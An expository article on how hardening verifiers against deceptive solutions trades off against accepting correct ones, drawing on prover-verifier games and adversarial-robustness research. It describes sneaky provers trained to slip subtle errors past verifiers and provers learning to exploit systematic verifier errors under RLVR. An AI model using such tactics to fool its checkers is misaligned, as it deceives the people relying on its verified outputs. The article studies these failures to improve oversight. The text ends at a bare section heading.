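# The trade-off between verifier robustness and acceptance of correct solutions

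## What do robustness and acceptance mean for a verifier?

A verifier is a model, test suite or fixed rule that reads a proposed solution to a problem and accepts or rejects it. The model that wrote the solution is called the prover. Some verifiers compare a final answer with an answer key, and some run submitted code against unit tests. Others are large language models (LLMs) prompted to look for mistakes in a proof. Developers use the verdicts to choose which of a prover's attempts to keep. They also use them to train the prover through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the prover writes several solutions to a problem, the verifier marks each one, and an update makes the accepted ones more likely.

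Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. They can reject a correct solution, which is a false rejection, or accept an incorrect one, which is a false acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of these errors, gives simple examples of both. A checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and some LLM judges accept a response consisting of a single colon. False rejections of proofs are harder to spot. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking advanced proofs, describes a verifier that rejects a valid stability argument for using a standard linear approximation without restating the routine derivation. In another example, the verifier rejects a proof that builds the Borel sets, a basic family of sets in measure theory, from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both produce the same family.

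A verifier is robust to the extent that it rejects incorrect solutions, including those made to deceive it. Its acceptance rate is the share of correct solutions it accepts. Hardening is any change meant to make a verifier accept fewer incorrect solutions, such as training on deceptive examples, a stricter prompt, repeated checks or added tests. A hardened verifier may also reject more correct solutions.

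Both error rates depend on a choice about what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is correct if the designer cares only about the answer, but is a false acceptance if the designer cares about the reasoning. Proof benchmarks require a similar choice about minor flaws. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) used two sets of proofs that human experts had graded from 0 to 7, and counted only a 7 as correct. Under that rule, accepting a proof graded 6 is a false acceptance. They also tried a rule that counts 6s as correct, which makes accepting the same proof right.

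### The prover–verifier game

Provers and verifiers come from computational complexity theory, which studies how a limited but trusted checker can get reliable answers from a powerful but untrusted party. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a training game for neural networks. The verifier scores well when it answers a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover scores well whenever the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no. In one task, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learns to look there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier checks that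 patch and answers "no".

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the problem becomes known. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to it, and the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. In the versions that work best, the verifier commits first, before it knows the problem. Reaching an equilibrium is then necessary and sufficient for a reliable protocol. The verifier in these versions has to choose a rule that works against whatever the prover tries next.

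Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, brought the game to language models at OpenAI, using grade-school mathematics problems. A single prover model plays two roles, which its prompt assigns. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. Let v be the score, between 0 and 1, that the verifier gives a solution. Let q be 1 if the solution fits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and 0 if it does not. The reward r(v, q) then has to meet two conditions:

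- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂;
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not, and among those that fit, the more convincing earns more. The verifier, usually a far smaller model, pays a penalty for misjudging solutions, half of them from each role. (The reward that worked best in practice bends the first condition, because it gives every solution with a below-average score the same flat penalty.)

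In each round of training, a new verifier trains on solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, and then the prover trains against that verifier. The verifier learns to catch the mistakes in those earlier solutions, so the sneaky prover can earn its reward only with mistakes that are harder to detect. Kirchner and colleagues report that sneaky solutions from early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones contained only one. In one later solution, the mistake was translating the problem's wording into the wrong equation. A subtle error is a mistake like this, small enough that the wrong solution still looks correct.

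A verifier can encounter deceptive solutions even if nobody builds a sneaky prover and the prover has no intention to deceive. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random verifier errors, which are unrelated to a response's features, from systematic ones, which depend on a feature such as the response's format or a keyword. A prover can learn to trigger only the systematic errors, and RLVR will reinforce the trigger because the update treats deserved and undeserved acceptances the same way.

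### Soundness and completeness

A verifier should accept correct solutions and no incorrect ones. Complexity theory calls the first property completeness and the second soundness. The formal definitions are less symmetrical. In the version that Anil and colleagues use, a verifier is sound if no prover can trick it into a wrong "yes", and complete if at least one prover can always convince it when "yes" is right.

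A verifier can therefore be complete in the formal sense and still reject most of the correct solutions that ordinary provers write, as long as some prover has learned the form it accepts. In the image task, a prover that described the plus sign truthfully in some other code would not convince a verifier that reads only coordinates. We can therefore infer little from a proof of completeness about the acceptance rate on solutions not written for this verifier.

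Later definitions tie completeness to a particular prover. Kirchner and colleagues require that the helpful prover always be correct and that the verifier always accept its solutions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this conflates the prover's skill with the verifier's behaviour, since a prover may get some problems wrong and still write perfectly checkable solutions to the rest. They instead require the verifier to accept whenever the prover's answer is correct. The acceptance rate measures how close a real verifier comes to meeting this condition.

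Real verifiers fall short of both properties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which uses off-the-shelf LLMs as both prover and verifier, attributes both failures to the verifier's limited knowledge. Near the limit of what it knows about a field, an LLM verifier may reject sound arguments and miss flawed ones. Kirchner and colleagues settle for weaker versions of the two properties, namely a high acceptance rate on the helpful prover's correct solutions and a low false-acceptance rate on attacks found with limited optimisation.

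A false-acceptance rate applies only to the attackers it was measured against. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the prover, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, was given the right answers to hard science questions and told to defend a wrong one to a smaller verifier, Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the count rose to 18 of 198 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. As the paper warns, neither figure estimates soundness, because the runs covered only two scripted strategies and a prover trained against this verifier might do much better.

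### Two names for the same error

Papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways, so readers should check how each one defines them. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, call the rejection of a correct proof a false negative, as do most others, including *AdvancedMathBench*. Naik and colleagues, who study the same task and partly the same data, call it a false positive. This makes sense if the verifier is seen as a detector of errors, so that a "positive" means it has reported an error. The false-positive rates in these two papers therefore measure opposite kinds of mistake.

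| Solution | Verdict | Outcome | Usual name | Name in Naik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept | Correct acceptance | True positive | True negative |
| Correct | Reject | False rejection | False negative | False positive |
| Incorrect | Accept | False acceptance | False positive | False negative |
| Incorrect | Reject | Correct rejection | True negative | True positive |

### The curve and the threshold

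Many verifiers score a solution and accept it if the score is above a threshold. With a high threshold, the verifier accepts few solutions, correct or incorrect, and with a low one it accepts nearly all of them. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection, shows every pair of acceptance rate and false-acceptance rate that a verifier reaches as its threshold moves. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the curve for a fixed problem and a fixed prover, because the same verifier can have a different curve if either changes.

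Youden's J, the acceptance rate minus the false-acceptance rate, is a common way to summarise a point on the curve in one number. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for one that accepts wrong solutions more often than correct ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe J as the height of the point above the diagonal line of random guessing. In their model, a prover trained on the verdicts gets better if J is positive and worse if J is negative. Naik and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to (1 + J)/2.

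J gives both errors the same weight, so it doesn't show which one a verifier makes more often. Among the verifiers that Gupta and Joshi list, an LLM rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones on a set of mathematics problems, for a J of 0.50. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, also on their list, rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones, for a J of 0.59. The test sets differed, so the comparison is loose, but the J values are close even though the LLM more often accepted incorrect answers and the reward model more often rejected correct ones.

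### A worked example

Suppose a verifier's scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. Correct solutions have a mean score of 2. Careless errors have a mean of −1, and subtle errors, which look more like correct solutions, have a mean of 1. The verifier accepts any solution that scores at least 0.5.

The verifier then accepts 93% of correct solutions, 7% of careless errors and 69% of subtle errors. If nine in ten of the errors in a test set are careless, the measured false-acceptance rate is about 13%, which mostly hides the verifier's weakness on subtle errors. If a prover learns to make only subtle errors, the rate rises to 69% with no change in the verifier.

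One remedy is to raise the threshold. Reducing the acceptance of subtle errors to 7% requires a threshold of 2.5, which is half a standard deviation above the mean of the correct solutions, so the verifier now accepts only 31% of correct solutions. J against subtle errors stays at 0.24 because the two error rates have swapped values. J is highest, at 0.38, when the threshold is 1.5, where the verifier still accepts 31% of subtle errors and rejects 31% of correct solutions.

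The other remedy is to train the verifier to recognise subtle errors. If training lowers their mean score from 1 to −1 and changes nothing else, the threshold can stay at 0.5. The verifier then accepts 7% of subtle errors and still accepts 93% of correct solutions.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | Careless errors accepted | Subtle errors accepted | J against subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
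| Original, threshold 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 69% | 0.24 |
| Original, threshold 2.5 | 31% | 0.02% | 7% | 0.24 |
| Retrained, subtle errors at −1, threshold 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 7% | 0.87 |
| Retrained, subtle errors at −1 and correct solutions at 1, threshold 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 7% | 0.62 |

Hardening can thus do two quite different things. It can move the threshold along a fixed curve, in which case every gain in robustness costs some acceptance, or it can improve the curve, in which case it need not cost any. With normal scores of equal spread, the curve depends only on the distance d between the two means, measured in standard deviations:

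acceptance rate = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(false-acceptance rate)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At a false-acceptance rate of 7%, a distance of 1 allows an acceptance rate of 31%, and a distance of 3 allows 93%. No choice of threshold gets from the first figure to the second.

Raising the threshold is still sometimes sensible. If half of all solutions are correct and every error is subtle, raising the original verifier's threshold from 0.5 to 2.5 increases the share of accepted solutions that are correct from 57% to 82%. That may be worthwhile for someone who doesn't mind losing good solutions, but the retrained verifier reaches 93% without that loss.

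Training is unlikely to leave the scores of correct solutions unchanged, as the third row of the table assumes, because subtle errors resemble correct solutions and a verifier that learns to reject one may start to reject the other. The last row supposes that training also lowers the mean score of correct solutions from 2 to 1. At the old threshold, the verifier then accepts 69% of correct solutions, down from 93%, and 7% of subtle errors. This is still a large improvement in the curve for subtle errors, since the original verifier accepted only 31% of correct solutions when its threshold was set to accept 7% of subtle errors. Someone who looked only at the acceptance rate at the old threshold would miss this improvement and see the usual trade-off between robustness and acceptance. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 restores the 93% acceptance rate, with 31% of subtle errors accepted, compared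 with 69% for the original verifier. But the verifier then also accepts 31% of careless errors, up from 7%, so the curve for careless errors has got worse.

To tell the two effects apart, one has to compare acceptance rates at equal false-acceptance rates and on the same mix of errors. This is difficult when a verifier gives only a verdict and no score, because its results then provide one point on the curve. Repeated checks can provide a score. Naik and colleagues built a verifier that makes 12 separate checks of a proof and accepts it if at least 8 of them approve. The number of approvals is the score, and 8 is the threshold. Raising the threshold to 12 gives a form of what Huang and colleagues call pessimistic verification, in which a single objection is enough to reject a proof. This change moves the verifier along its curve, whereas writing better prompts for the 12 checks can change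 the curve itself.

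## Does the robustness–accuracy trade-off in image classification carry over to verifiers?

Researchers have studied a similar trade-off in image classifiers for years. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Most tests cap the change to each pixel at a limit, ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 of the brightness range. A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when the attacker picks the worst alteration within the limit.

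The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm finds the alteration of a training image that most increases the classifier's loss, then updates the classifier to give the altered image the original's label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training images were few, particularly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With the full training sets, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy, and stronger attacks during training lowered it further.

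*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimated the accuracy loss for all 186 classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The gaps below cover the 90 for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for an undefended model of exactly the same architecture.

| Test | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to undefended model (points) | Most robust model: ordinary / robust |
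|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total (ℓ₂) change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 78.8% / 62.1% |

These gaps are rough estimates. The undefended accuracies come from separate papers with their own training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust models on the two 8/255 tests used extra training data, which probably makes their accuracy loss look smaller. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The loss is also not fixed, since the mean ordinary accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

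### A model in which the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues use a toy problem to argue that some loss of accuracy may be inevitable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, each weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for ordinary accuracy will rely on this average and give almost no weight to x₁.

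Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. That is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which leaves the average right only 0.1% of the time. The same change hardly affects x₁, whose value is 1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that against this attacker, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

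In 5% of examples, x₁ points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it follows the weak features at least four times out of five when the two disagree. The attack makes the weak features point to the wrong label, so they now disagree with x₁ in the other 95% of examples, where x₁ is right. The classifier can't distinguish this disagreement from the earlier one, so it still follows the weak features and gets at most a fifth of these examples right, which is 19% of the total. In the remaining 5%, x₁ and the weak features now both point to the wrong label. More training data would not raise the 19% limit, because it follows from the data distribution.

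*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack can produce inputs that are not proper adversarial examples by the paper's definition. In its example, y = 1, but x₁ happens to be −1 and a weak feature is at η. After the attacker moves the weak feature to −η, both features point to −1, so −1 is the more probable label given the features alone. Whether the classifier has made a mistake then depends on whether the true label is the one that generated the example or the one its features now suggest.

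### Natural error and boundary error

An attack can succeed on an image for one of two reasons. The classifier may have been wrong about the image already, or it may have been right but so close to changing its answer that a small alteration was enough. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use this to split the error rate under attack:

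robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the error rate on unaltered inputs. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives a toy example that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, which is the lowest possible.

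TRADES, the training method Zhang and colleagues propose, lets the user choose how much of one error to accept for less of the other. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever the classifier's output on an image differs from its output on the worst nearby alteration. The penalty doesn't use the true label. On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 cut boundary error from 64.8% to 31.1% but raised natural error from 8.7% to 18.3%. The trade-off worsened as the weight increased. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points and raised robust accuracy by 11.2, whereas going from 4 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.4. On MNIST, going through the whole range of weights lowered ordinary accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points, so the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

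### Can a classifier be both accurate and robust?

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires classes that overlap after an attacker has altered the images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image classes do. For each training image, they measured the distance to the nearest image of a different class, defined as the largest difference in any pixel. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it was 0.094, or three times the limit, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

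They then prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated in this way. Suppose images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If an attacker alters an image by less than r, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The toy problem has a trade-off because its classes are not separated.

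The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. Using the nearest-class rule would require every possible image of every class, and the measured distances apply only to the images in the datasets. Still, the result suggests that the cause of the lost accuracy may lie in training, and Yang and colleagues found a large failure to generalise. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model labelled 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, while a normally trained model labelled 93.8% of the test images correctly. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, recovered some of the loss. On the house numbers, it raised one robust method's ordinary accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and its robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. On CIFAR-10, the robust models still lagged well behind, with a best ordinary accuracy of 86.4%.

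*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how correct training examples can increase a model's error on new data. In its example, a linear model has three inputs, the true weights of the first two are 1 and 0, and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit its data. The only training example involves just the third input, so the learner sets the first two weights to 0. If a second, correctly labelled example has inputs 1, 1 and 0, its target is 1, and the smallest first two weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further from its own. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first, the average squared error on new data goes up.

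Robust self-training counteracts this with unlabelled data. A model trained in the ordinary way first predicts labels for a large pool of unlabelled inputs. The robust model is then trained to stay close to those predictions and to resist alterations. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, this keeps ordinary error no higher than the ordinary model's and makes robust error equal to ordinary error. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, robust self-training beat plain adversarial training on ordinary and robust accuracy at every labelled training set size they tested.

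They also report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 loses less accuracy as the labelled training set grows, and infer that the loss might vanish with unlimited data. This is hard to reconcile with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that the loss appears only once the training set is large enough. So it is still unclear whether more training images alone would remove the trade-off.

### Changes that alter correctness

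All of this work assumes that the attacker leaves the true label unchanged. A photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph of a cat. Adversarial training can therefore reuse the original image's label, and the TRADES penalty needs no label.

Small perturbations of an image usually leave its label unchanged, but a small edit to a solution can make it incorrect. Flipping one sign can invalidate a correct proof, while renaming every variable leaves it correct despite changing much more of the text. A verifier has to detect the sign error and ignore the renaming. If a developer applied the TRADES penalty, which discourages a model from changing its output under small perturbations, to small edits of correct proofs, the verifier would learn to accept subtle errors.

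Kirchner and colleagues describe how they train the verifier in their prover–verifier game as adversarial training, but their method avoids this problem. They give each solution its own label by comparing its final answer with the known one. The loss then falls as the verifier scores a correct solution further above an incorrect one to the same question. Unlike TRADES, which pulls the scores of similar inputs together, this loss pushes the scores of correct and incorrect solutions apart, however similar they look.

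Image classifiers can also fail this way. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) distinguishes two kinds of failure. A classifier is too sensitive if a small alteration changes its answer but not the true label, and too invariant if a small alteration changes the true label but not its answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels makes people read a handwritten 3 as a 5, but the robust classifiers still classify it as a 3.

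To measure this, they altered MNIST digits so as to change what people would see, and asked 40 people to label the results. They then looked at the digits whose label had changed in people's eyes. When the alterations affected only a few pixels, an undefended classifier agreed with the people on 80% of these digits, while three classifiers designed to resist such alterations agreed on between 38% and 58%. When the limit was a change of 0.3 to any pixel, the undefended classifier agreed on 33% and one adversarially trained for that limit agreed on none. (The samples were small, since only about a fifth of the alterations at this limit succeeded in changing people's minds.)

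One of the classifiers they attacked was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand within that limit, its label matched the one people gave 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep giving the original label, which was now wrong for most of these digits.

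Tramèr and colleagues trace both failures to using a simple distance to decide which changes matter. They prove that finding a distance that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as the classification task. The same reasoning applies to proofs, because a measure that could reliably tell harmless edits from harmful ones would already be a verifier. Developers therefore can't specify in advance a size of edit that the verifier should ignore.

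Hardening a verifier should therefore cause the opposite error from hardening an image classifier. Hardening an image classifier makes it more invariant, and too much invariance makes it miss real changes. A verifier that accepts a subtle error is already too invariant, because its verdict stays the same when correctness changes. Hardening has to make it more sensitive, and it may become sensitive to the wrong things, such as unfamiliar notation or the omission of a routine step. The error to expect from a hardened verifier is thus the rejection of correct solutions. *AdvancedMathBench*'s example of a valid stability argument, rejected for leaving out a standard derivation, fits this pattern. The MNIST results support the mechanism, but they don't show how often it occurs with proofs or programs.

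Some attacks on verifiers resemble attacks on image classifiers. A prover can add confident wording, the expected format or a keyword to a wrong solution without fixing the mistake. The solution is still wrong, so the verdict should not change, and it makes sense to train a verifier to keep its verdict the same under such edits. This training might even raise the acceptance rate, because a verifier that ignores presentation won't reject correct solutions for being oddly presented.

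### Which causes carry over

The problem of useful but forgeable cues carries over almost exactly. Suppose the label in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues is whether a solution is correct, x₁ is a check that gives the right result with probability p = 0.95, and the weak features are the many cues, such as tidy layout and familiar phrasing, that correct solutions tend to share. If a prover can forge all these cues in its incorrect solutions, the verifier has only x₁ to tell them from correct ones. By the same algebra, a verifier that accepts at least 1 − δ of correct solutions rejects at most pδ/(1 − p) of the forged ones, so one that accepts 99% of correct solutions must also accept at least 81% of forgeries. A verifier that relies on x₁ alone accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of forgeries.

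The objection to the original attack is weak here, because a wrong proof written in the style of a correct one is still wrong. The bound also implies that a more reliable check would help. If the check were right 99% of the time, the verifier could accept 99% of correct solutions and only 1% of forgeries, which would improve the ROC curve itself rather than move the verifier along it. A better verifier could make the check more reliable, and so could a prover that writes its solutions so that they can be checked more reliably. Image classification has no equivalent of such a prover.

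The part of the trade-off that comes from limited network capacity should carry over too. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with TRADES. As they raised the weight of the robustness penalty from its lowest to its highest setting, the smaller network's ordinary accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5%, and its robust accuracy also fell. The larger network stayed at 99.6% and became more robust. This is a single easy dataset, but it suggests that a network may lose accuracy because it is too small to learn a more complicated boundary. Verifiers are often small compared with their provers, as in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments. For proofs written in a formal language, a simple program can check every step without accepting incorrect proofs or rejecting correct ones. So correct and incorrect proofs are not inherently hard to separate, and the difficulty with informal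 proofs comes largely from limits on what the verifier can work out.

Limited data is the third cause that carries over. Subtle errors are costly to collect and label, and Raghunathan and colleagues' example shows that even perfectly labelled ones could change a verifier's judgement of solutions unlike any in its training set. A possible remedy, based on self-training, is to keep the hardened verifier's scores close to the original's on a large pool of ordinary solutions. But that would also preserve the original's mistakes. If the pool contains subtle errors that the original accepted, the hardened verifier would learn to accept them again. The proof for linear regression shows only that the new model will do no worse than the old one on ordinary inputs.

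The reassuring result about well-separated image classes does not carry over to verifiers. Photographs of different classes are several times further apart than an attacker can reach, but a correct and an incorrect proof may differ by one symbol, so the theorem of Yang and colleagues gives no guarantee when distance is measured in text edits. The sizes of the losses don't carry over either. The gaps of 4 to 14 points on RobustBench are the accuracy that image classifiers lose when they are trained to ignore pixel changes up to a chosen limit. Attacks on a verifier have no such limit, and how many correct solutions a verifier stops accepting after hardening has to be measured on solutions.

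## What happened to acceptance in the prover–verifier experiments?

Prover–verifier games seem well suited to measuring the trade-off between robustness and acceptance, since they make a verifier more robust against a prover that keeps adapting to it. Papers on these games test robustness in several ways, but they measure acceptance of correct solutions much less often.

### Two toy tasks

Anil and colleagues measured both robustness and acceptance. Besides the image task, they used a simpler game in which the prover receives a bit, 0 or 1, and sends the verifier one of 16 tokens. The verifier has to name the bit from the token alone, while the prover's goal is always to make it answer 1. The prover cannot send the token "1" when the bit is 0, or the token "0" when the bit is 1. A reliable protocol is therefore for the prover to send "1" whenever it can, and for the verifier to answer 1 only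 when it receives that token.

The verifier could have reached high accuracy in training by learning some habit of this particular prover instead of such a protocol. To test this, Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and attacked it in two ways. They kept training the prover against it, and they used an optimiser to adjust the messages directly to maximise the verifier's "yes" score. On both tasks, the verifier still answered "yes" in every case where that was correct. It gave wrong "yes" answers only in the image task with directly optimised messages, at a rate of about 1%.

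They compared these verifiers with others that had trained alongside a cooperative prover, which earned its reward when the verifier got the answer right. The comparison verifiers also accepted every correct case, but under attack they accepted every incorrect one too. (The paper's tables label this measure precision and give it as 0, which is impossible for a verifier that accepts every correct case. The captions call it specificity, the share of incorrect cases that the verifier rejects, and that reading fits.)

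Hardening did not reduce acceptance in these experiments, but the tasks made this easy. Both tasks have a perfect check that the verifier can carry out, since it only has to recognise a token or look at a small patch of an image. The reported scores are also favourable. Training on the bit game continued until the frozen verifier scored perfectly. On the image task, performance fluctuated throughout training, and the results come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs. Anil and colleagues measured acceptance with a prover optimised to persuade the verifier being tested, so a score of 100% shows completeness only in the formal sense.

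### Training with language models

The grade-school mathematics problems that Kirchner and colleagues used have no such perfect check. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Both models returned to their original weights at the start of each round, so only the training data could make a later verifier differ from an earlier one.

In round 0, the verifier's training data consist of solutions from the untrained prover. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replace some of these. Each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and the total per problem stays fixed. This mixture probably protects acceptance, because the training data still include correct solutions in the untrained prover's style. But Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture's proportions by checking whether robustness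 rose from round to round, and didn't report a similar check for acceptance.

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. If it gives the correct one a score of V₁ and the incorrect one a score of V₂, its loss is

−log σ(V₁ − V₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

plus a small penalty on the squares of the scores. The main term depends only on the difference, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same value as scores of −1 and −3. The penalty pulls scores towards 0, but nothing in the training sets a threshold above which the verifier accepts a solution. Kirchner and colleagues chose this loss for engineering convenience. In early experiments, a standard loss that judges each solution separately led to the same overall dynamics.

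The prover's reward is relative too. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem and the verifier scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1. The mean is 1, so the relative scores are 2, 1, −1 and −2. An above-average solution earns its relative score if it is correct and loses that amount if it is wrong, while every below-average solution earns −1. If only the second solution is wrong, the rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The two correct solutions with below-average scores get the same penalty as the wrong one. The prover therefore learns to avoid correct solutions that this verifier scores poorly, which makes any false rejections harder to find in the prover's later output.

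### What the robustness tests measured

To test the verifier from each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that play only the sneaky role, and counted the steps each took to find an exploit. Two of the three attacks counted as successful once 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored, on average, as high as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round. The third rewarded the prover only for its verifier score, and counted as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. The attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on a verifier from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

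None of these criteria depends on a threshold. If a later verifier had become stricter only by lowering all its scores by the same amount, the attacks would have taken as many steps as before. The extra steps therefore suggest that the verifier got better at separating correct solutions from deceptive ones, which improves the ROC curve. But this evidence is indirect, because the number of steps also depends on how easily a prover finds the remaining weaknesses.

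Another test has the verifier score n solutions from the helpful prover of the same round, half of them correct, and measures how often the top-scoring solution is correct. This share also rose over the rounds. Because half the solutions are always correct, the rise can't be due to the prover becoming more accurate. But the verifier and the prover both changed between rounds, so the improvement may come partly from solutions that are easier to check. The test also provides little information about false rejection, because only the top-scoring solution counts. With n = 100, a verifier would succeed even if it ranked one correct solution first and the other 49 correct solutions last.

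The human tests have a similar limitation. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgements after excluding four people who did no better than chance. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged solutions from the original model, which solved far fewer problems. In contrast, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers as on less optimised ones.

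Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so accuracy here is balanced accuracy, which gives both errors the same weight. The rise could therefore reflect fewer false rejections, fewer false acceptances or both. (People also seemed to get worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.)

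Kirchner and colleagues' paper does not give the false-rejection rate, the share of the helpful prover's correct solutions that the verifier rejects, in its text or figures. The closest thing is a plot of the average scores of correct and incorrect solutions during training. Converting an average into an acceptance rate would require the spread of the scores and a threshold. Readers also can't compare the averages across rounds, because each round's verifier has its own scale. They would need a pair of error rates for each round, like those Gupta and Joshi list for other verifiers.

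### When the game failed

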